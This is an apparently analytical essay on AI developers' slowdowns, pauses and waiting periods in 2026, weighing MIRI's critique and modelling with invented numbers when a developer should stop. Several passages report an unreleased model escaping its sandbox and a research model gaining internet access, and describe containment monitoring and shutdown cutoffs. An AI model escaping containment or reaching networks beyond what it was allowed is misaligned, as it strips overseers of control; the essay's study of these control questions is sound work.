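The executives' agreement met resistance within days. On September 14 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, had already dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know their calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture (rules that serve the companies they regulate) or an "election-season psyop".

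Sacks had a point, since a company can slow its own work without anyone's permission. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals, and Amodei's second step was meant to prevent that.

Agreements between rivals carry a legal risk because antitrust law restricts deals to limit what they sell. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let the companies hold safety talks.

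The public statements of September 12 set no limit on anyone's output. Amodei next wanted an agreement to cap the rate of progress, which would come closer to what the subscribers alleged. A law imposing the same cap on every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to make a deal with one another.

The White House later accepted part of the programme. Amodei wrote in November that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence called for steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

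### OpenAI's pauses and the November models

OpenAI paused some of its work twice, once before Amodei's essay and once after. It announced the first pause on August 18. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident as background, along with preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI said it would secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more alignment research.

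Reports differ on how much training OpenAI paused. Heath (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026) wrote that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026) described a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the training in which a model learns from scores. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, so the pause did not delay the model's release for long.

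The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the pause covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. According to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Verge, OpenAI also stopped running these models with tools.

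OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. The company also reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

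These pauses followed an incident, and there was a fault to repair before work resumed. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a broader "capability pause", in which a company stops all frontier training runs, and perhaps also smaller experiments aimed at raising capabilities, while its staff move to alignment or products. This goes further than a slowdown but, unlike MIRI's halt, binds only one company.

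| Measure | What stops or waits | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Some reinforcement learning, as Axios described it | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve later models | 14 days after training |
| MIRI's proposed halt | Training above set limits, and research that would make those limits ineffective | Until it is safe to continue |

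Both companies released stronger models soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* appeared on November 9, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* came out the same month. Neither the incidents nor the pauses had led to anything like a halt, though the releases were consistent with the September promises, since Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast.

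It is harder to tell whether the companies had slowed down at all, because that requires knowing when the models would otherwise have appeared. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, but most of that year came before the essay.

### Anthropic's fourteen days

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a more specific slowdown. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous models. It would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The aim is to keep recursive self-improvement from running without human intervention or understanding.

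Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The delay this causes is shorter than the wait, because researchers can go on using the previous model. As a rough calculation, suppose that a new model would make research g times as fast as its predecessor does. A wait of w days then delays progress by

w × (1 − 1/g).

A 14-day wait delays research by 7 days if the new model doubles the speed of research, and by less than 3 days if it raises the speed by a quarter.

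The AI Futures Project has a more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that if Anthropic's 14-day rule applied throughout the takeoff, AI able to automate all AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges. Anthropic also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued. The modeled effect of that delay is only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

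Lifland called the waiting period promising and thought the experiment worthwhile as practice. But he does not think developers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Governments would then negotiate either Plan A or a shutdown. Development would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible.

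Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was harsher. After the September essay, he had used an image like MIRI's driver in fog, in which Amodei proposed slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he decided that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. He supposed that Claude might take six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter, for the reason given above.

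Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions the premise behind such small steps. Amodei writes that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz accepts that careless developers make matters worse and that safeguards handle most of the problems of today's systems, but he says Amodei asserts without argument that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for the systems that come next.

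The waiting period could help with a sudden jump if the jump happened during training and evaluators recognized it within the 14 days. They could then try to keep the new model from building its successor. But Anthropic's rule covers only research that improves future models' capabilities, so the company's staff could already be using the new model for other work.

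## A developer's choice when the critic has no rival plan

Before the incidents of 2026, a developer had mainly MIRI's argument to go on. Suppose a developer accepts that its own alignment agenda would fail if capabilities suddenly generalized, and replies that MIRI's would fail too. MIRI agrees, so the reply is true, but the developer still has to decide whether to train the next model.

### What a critic's conduct can show

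Logic textbooks usually class tu quoque as a fallacy of relevance. *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin, 2008) gives the example of a father who smokes and tells his son not to, because smoking is unhealthy and addictive. The son points out that his father smokes, but that doesn't make cigarettes any less unhealthy. Likewise, MIRI's failure to find a better plan doesn't remove a fault in a developer's plan.

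Aikin thinks the son may still have a point about trust. People often accept advice on the adviser's authority, and an adviser who regularly ignores his own advice may not believe it. But this point applies only if the adviser's situation is similar to the listener's and his conduct is recent. A father who stays up later than his small child isn't a hypocrite about bedtimes, because adults need less sleep, and an atheist isn't a hypocrite for having been an altar boy thirty years ago.

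By these standards MIRI is not hypocritical. It tells companies not to build a superintelligence and is not building one either. Its own plan to build one is more than a decade old. Its 2022 advice to aim for a pivotal act is harder to reconcile with its present position, but it has since changed its strategy.

A critic's record can also cast doubt on his competence. The failure of MIRI's research programme, for example, casts doubt on its forecasts about research. Aikin adds that a listener who doesn't know a field may reasonably suspect that an unreliable speaker has picked convenient evidence. That suspicion matters less for a frontier developer, whose researchers can check the argument themselves.

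If an adviser has every reason and opportunity to follow his own advice and still doesn't, the advice may be impracticable. Aikin shows how a critic can use such a failure to support his own case, a move he calls "tu quoque judo". Al Gore campaigned against carbon emissions and travelled by plane. If even he could not avoid flying, that supports his complaint that governments and industry had done too little to provide alternatives. The father who can't stop smoking is likewise evidence that cigarettes are addictive.

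MIRI can make the same argument. The failure of MIRI's research is some evidence for its claim that the problem is hard, so a developer who cites that failure partly supports MIRI's criticism of the developer's own plan.

*Casting the First Stone* (2006), by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, asks who is in a position to condemn terrorists. A critic can lose that position by having done something similar, or by sharing responsibility for the act he condemns. The act may still be wrong, and the critic may be right to think so. The complaint that Yudkowsky helped to start the AI race is about shared responsibility, which might make it awkward for him to blame Altman but has no bearing on whether OpenAI's next model will be safe.

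*Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments* (Lumer, 2011) describes the traditional view that a tu quoque reply is a legitimate request for coherence but not a good argument. A developer can fairly ask MIRI how its criticism fits with what it recommends. Since January 2024 MIRI has had a coherent answer, which is that nobody should build the system yet.

### When nobody has found an alternative

A developer might also use the same facts to argue that the existing plan is probably broadly right, because many capable people have looked for a better one and found none.

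Scientists sometimes reason this way. For decades before the Large Hadron Collider tested the idea, particle physicists were confident that the Higgs mechanism was real, partly because they could find no other way to account for the data. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, asked whether such confidence is justified. Let T be the claim that a theory fits all past and future observations, and F the fact that scientists have searched hard for an alternative without finding one. They proved that, under certain assumptions,

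P(T | F) > P(T).

A failed search for alternatives supports a theory indirectly. It suggests that few alternatives exist, which makes it more likely that scientists have already found a correct theory. The proof assumes that the search bears on the theory only through the number of alternatives. It also assumes that extra alternatives never raise the probability that a search finds nothing or that the current theory is correct. A sceptic can escape the conclusion by being certain that infinitely many alternatives exist, but not by merely thinking it possible.

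A search can also fail because the problem is too hard for the people working on it. Dawid and colleagues point out that F supports this explanation too, and may support it more strongly than it supports the theory. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that few alternatives exist and, independently, a 50% chance that the problem is too hard for present-day science. The theory has a 60% chance of being correct if there are few alternatives and a 20% chance if there are many. The chance that scientists find no alternative is as follows.

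| | Problem within reach | Problem too hard |
|---|---|---|
| Few alternatives | 60% | 90% |
| Many alternatives | 10% | 80% |

A failed search raises the chance that the theory is correct from 40% to 45%, and the chance that the problem is too hard from 50% to 71%.

When researchers find no alternatives to a theory, the reason may be that few exist or that the researchers fell short. Which explanation gains more support depends on what people believed beforehand. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) considers someone who doubts that alternatives are scarce and finds it quite likely that researchers have not been diligent or clever enough. That person will mostly conclude that the researchers fell short. A field's record can strengthen the no-alternatives argument if earlier theories that also lacked alternatives went on to make successful predictions.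 Dawid later argued in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary starting beliefs are plausible in a successful research field. Research on aligning a superintelligence has no such record because nobody has built one.

Some philosophers reject the argument even for science. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that it will convince only those who already accept that something other than observation can support a theory. He sees no general reason why the truth of a hypothesis should depend on how many rivals it has. He also notes that the lack of an alternative is not usually enough to convict someone in court, because the accused gets the benefit of the doubt.

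Whatever its value in science, the argument doesn't carry over to plans. Something must explain the data physicists collect, so when one explanation drops out, the others usually become more likely. But a goal may have no workable plan. If few plans for aligning a superintelligence would work, any particular plan is less likely to be one of them, so everyone else's failure can be evidence against it. Dawid and colleagues assume the opposite about theories, that having fewer alternatives never counts against the one in hand.

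A developer can also do nothing, an option with no counterpart in a choice between theories of physics. Suppose climbers in a mountain hut know several routes to the summit, and all of them cross avalanche slopes. They should take the least dangerous one only if they have to leave the hut. Similarly, a developer should use the best available alignment agenda to build superintelligence only if building it is better than not building it.

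### If others would build it anyway

The strongest defence of continuing to build AI is that humanity as a whole can't stop. If one developer does, others will build the same system with worse methods.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) abandons that approach because, the company argues, if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others went ahead without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. When it announced the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic said it had hoped that by the time models became this capable, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would help. It said that some parts of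 its strategy had worked as it hoped and others had not.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in a personal post also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He allowed that a unilateral pause might one day be the best way to raise the alarm, but he didn't want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

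Amodei adds that a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals more careful. He tells people who accept a job at Anthropic to let the companies they turned down know which of its safety practices attracted them. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also accelerates the whole field.

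How good this defence is depends on how likely a rival is to build the system. The following numbers are invented to show how the reasoning works. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 0.20 if this developer proceeds. If it stops and a rival builds the system instead, the chance is 0.25, because the rival is less careful. If it stops and nobody builds the system soon, the chance is 0.05. Let q be the chance that a rival builds the system after this developer stops. The risk from stopping is then

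0.25q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.20q.

Stopping is safer when it leaves the chance of catastrophe below 0.20, which happens when q, the probability that a rival takes the developer's place, is below 0.75. By this calculation, a developer that puts q above 0.75 should proceed, even though its own system has a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe.

Now suppose that MIRI's critique persuades the developer that building is more dangerous than it thought, whoever does it. It adds 0.20 to the risk of its own system and to the risk of the rival's. The risk if nobody builds stays the same. Stopping is now safer when

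0.05 + 0.40q < 0.40,

or when q is below 0.875.

| | Before the critique | After the critique |
|---|---|---|
| This developer proceeds | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| It stops and a rival builds | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| It stops and nobody builds soon | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Stopping alone is safer if | q < 0.75 | q < 0.875 |

If the critique leads the developer to put q at 0.80, the developer's decision changes from proceeding to stopping, even though MIRI has given it no alignment method.

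If q is 0.95, stopping alone is still the wrong choice, with a risk of 0.43 against 0.40 for proceeding. But the developer now has a stronger reason to want an agreement that would stop its rivals as well. Suppose such an agreement would reduce q to 0.50. On the old figures, the risk under the agreement would be 0.15, which is 5 percentage points lower than the risk of proceeding. On the new figures it would be 0.25, which is 15 points lower, so MIRI's critique triples the agreement's value to this developer.

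The tu quoque reply also weakens the claim that rivals would build it worse. If no alignment agenda handles sudden capability generalization, this developer's agenda doesn't either, and its careful methods give it no advantage over a rival in that case. Suppose the original figures left jumps out, and the developer then accepts Ngo's 20% estimate for a jump and assumes that any plan would fail in one. Its own risk becomes

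0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.36,

and the rival's becomes

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40.

If the risk when nobody builds stays at 0.05, the advantage of careful methods shrinks from 5 points to 4, and stopping is safer when q is below about 0.89. The more likely the jump, the less it matters who builds the system. A developer can still argue that it is better placed than its rivals to prevent or notice a jump, but it has to explain how.

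### What the numbers leave out

The calculation assumes that if this developer proceeds, its own system is the only one that matters. In practice its rivals would probably carry on too. If both systems were built and each could cause a catastrophe independently, the risk on the original figures would be

1 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.40,

which is worse than the 0.25 from letting the rival build alone. So the defence works only if the careful developer's system somehow makes the rival's less dangerous. Amodei thinks that well-built AI will be among the best tools for defending against AI that somebody builds carelessly. A developer that relies on this needs to show that its system could provide such a defence in time.

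Every company can also make the same argument. If five developers each believe that their own methods are the safest, at least four of them are wrong, yet all five have a reason to proceed. Each sees the other four carrying on and concludes that q is high. Company leaders have a financial interest in reaching this conclusion, and even a slight bias matters because proceeding beats stopping by only 3 points at q = 0.95. If the developer has overestimated its rival's risk by 3 points, nearly all of that advantage disappears.

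The developer's own decision may also change q. A leading company's pause might persuade governments that the danger is real, but Karnofsky expects it would more likely look like crying wolf, because there may be a long period in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high either. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that one kind of risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large effort that included a randomized controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

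The calculation also leaves out time. A rival that would have built the system anyway might build it later if the leader stopped, especially if the rival had been copying the leader's methods. Even a six-month delay could help governments negotiate. But the 0.05 has to cover everything that might go wrong until somebody builds the system, and the risk could return to its old level after a short delay.

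Finally, the model includes only the chance of catastrophe, leaving out the diseases AI might cure and which government controls it. It also treats a catastrophe the developer causes as no worse than one the developer fails to prevent. Someone who thinks people have a special duty not to cause harm themselves would want much more than a 3-point advantage before taking a 40% risk with everybody's lives.

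### What a developer can do short of stopping alone

MIRI's reply to OpenAI notes that there are paths between never building superintelligence and building it as fast as possible. Some are open to a developer convinced that its rivals would carry on without it.

Aikin's example of a train robbery helps explain that developer's position. If all the passengers rushed the armed robber together, they could overpower him, but anyone who tried alone would be shot. A passenger who says that everyone should rush the robber is not a hypocrite for staying in his seat. A chief executive who wants all the companies to stop can likewise be sincere without stopping first, even though critics such as Sacks dared the companies to do so. But the comparison is too favorable to a frontier developer, which, unlike the seated passenger, adds to the danger every time it trains a more capable model.

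The developer can state its continuity assumption and test it. Google DeepMind has already published the assumption with its evidence. A company could go further by writing down, before each large training run, the scores it expects the new model to get. The forecast should cover trained behaviour, such as honesty and acceptance of shutdown, as well as ability. The company would also say how large an error would make it halt the run. This would answer the complaint that OpenAI never made clear what it meant by continuous progress, because a numerical forecast can turn out to be wrong.

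The objection is that no series of successful forecasts can rule out a jump in the next model. Suppose, generously, that every generation of models has the same independent chance of a jump. After ten generations without one, that chance could still be as high as 26% per generation, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 generations without a jump. And the model that breaks the forecast may already be dangerous. Testing at many points during training would help if the change took longer than the gap between tests. The main benefit is that the developer would notice smaller surprises and would have said in advance which of them should change its mind.

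A developer can also set conditions under which it will pause. These conditions can put useful pressure on the developer before they are met. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to certain kinds of misuse without something very like its original policy, which tied further progress to specific protections.

He nevertheless wanted the company to drop its implied commitment to pause unilaterally. Some of the later conditions called for security that he thought Anthropic could not achieve without stopping for years. Finding that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he did not want its staff to work under that pressure.

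The conditions are also hard to write. Under its current policy, Anthropic looks for "dramatic acceleration". This means progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by about 81. AI must also plausibly account for much of the increase, in a way that makes further acceleration likely. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026, and acknowledged that it had been difficult to define in practice. Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself oblige the company to stop.

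Outside evaluators could relieve some of the pressure that Karnofsky describes, because they don't lose money when a model crosses a threshold. METR, for example, was not convinced that Anthropic's July models were still below the early warning threshold. If a pause depended on such a judgement, a developer could settle in advance whose judgement counted by giving the evaluator the decision, though few companies would give up so much control.

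Anthropic itself decides how long its latest delay lasts. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. That condition is much looser than a test result that outsiders can check, but the delay shows that a company can hold a model back when no rule forces it to.

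A developer can also promise to stop if others do. Anthropic has made two limited promises of this kind, both about highly capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

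A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise to match the others. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. In the invented example, promises among companies would lower q only if they covered everyone able to build the system, including Chinese companies and government projects, and a company that would rather win the race than see it end has no reason to join.

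Conditional promises can also leave everybody waiting. If each of five developers promises to stop only after the other four have stopped, all five can keep their promises without ever stopping. Treaties often avoid this by taking effect on a set date after enough countries have ratified them. Developers could similarly name the companies that must sign and an inspector they would all accept. They might want a government to arrange this, given the antitrust suit over the September statements.

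Such promises are worth little if companies withdraw them when they become hard to keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticizes Anthropic for abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. GovAI is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and says it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave commitments in a policy that a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A narrow promise that a company will keep may persuade its rivals more than a broad one it is likely to withdraw, but only if the rivals can see that the company has kept its promise.

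The developer can also publicly support a halt while it carries on. Karnofsky quotes METR's 2023 advice to companies. METR thought a company might in some cases continue if it believed its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways to prevent it. The company should still tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe, and push for immediate limits on every developer. Karnofsky would now tone down the language about immediate danger, because he expects the evidence to remain unclear for a long time.

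Critics will say that a company gives up nothing by making such statements. If it calls for a halt while training larger models, it may appear to be advertising the models' power or trying to get the government to restrain its competitors. It can make its support more credible by accepting burdens now, for example by opening its data centres to inspectors, registering its chips, or backing a bill that would bind it as tightly as anyone else. These steps would also make a later halt easier to verify.

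Some developers could not honestly make the statement, including Anthropic as long as Amodei thinks a halt undesirable. But a developer that accepts MIRI's critique and continues only because it expects its rivals to continue could make it honestly. With q at 0.95 in the example, that developer thinks its own work has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. If it believes a halt would cut that chance to 25%, it has good reason to tell governments so, even while it continues to build.
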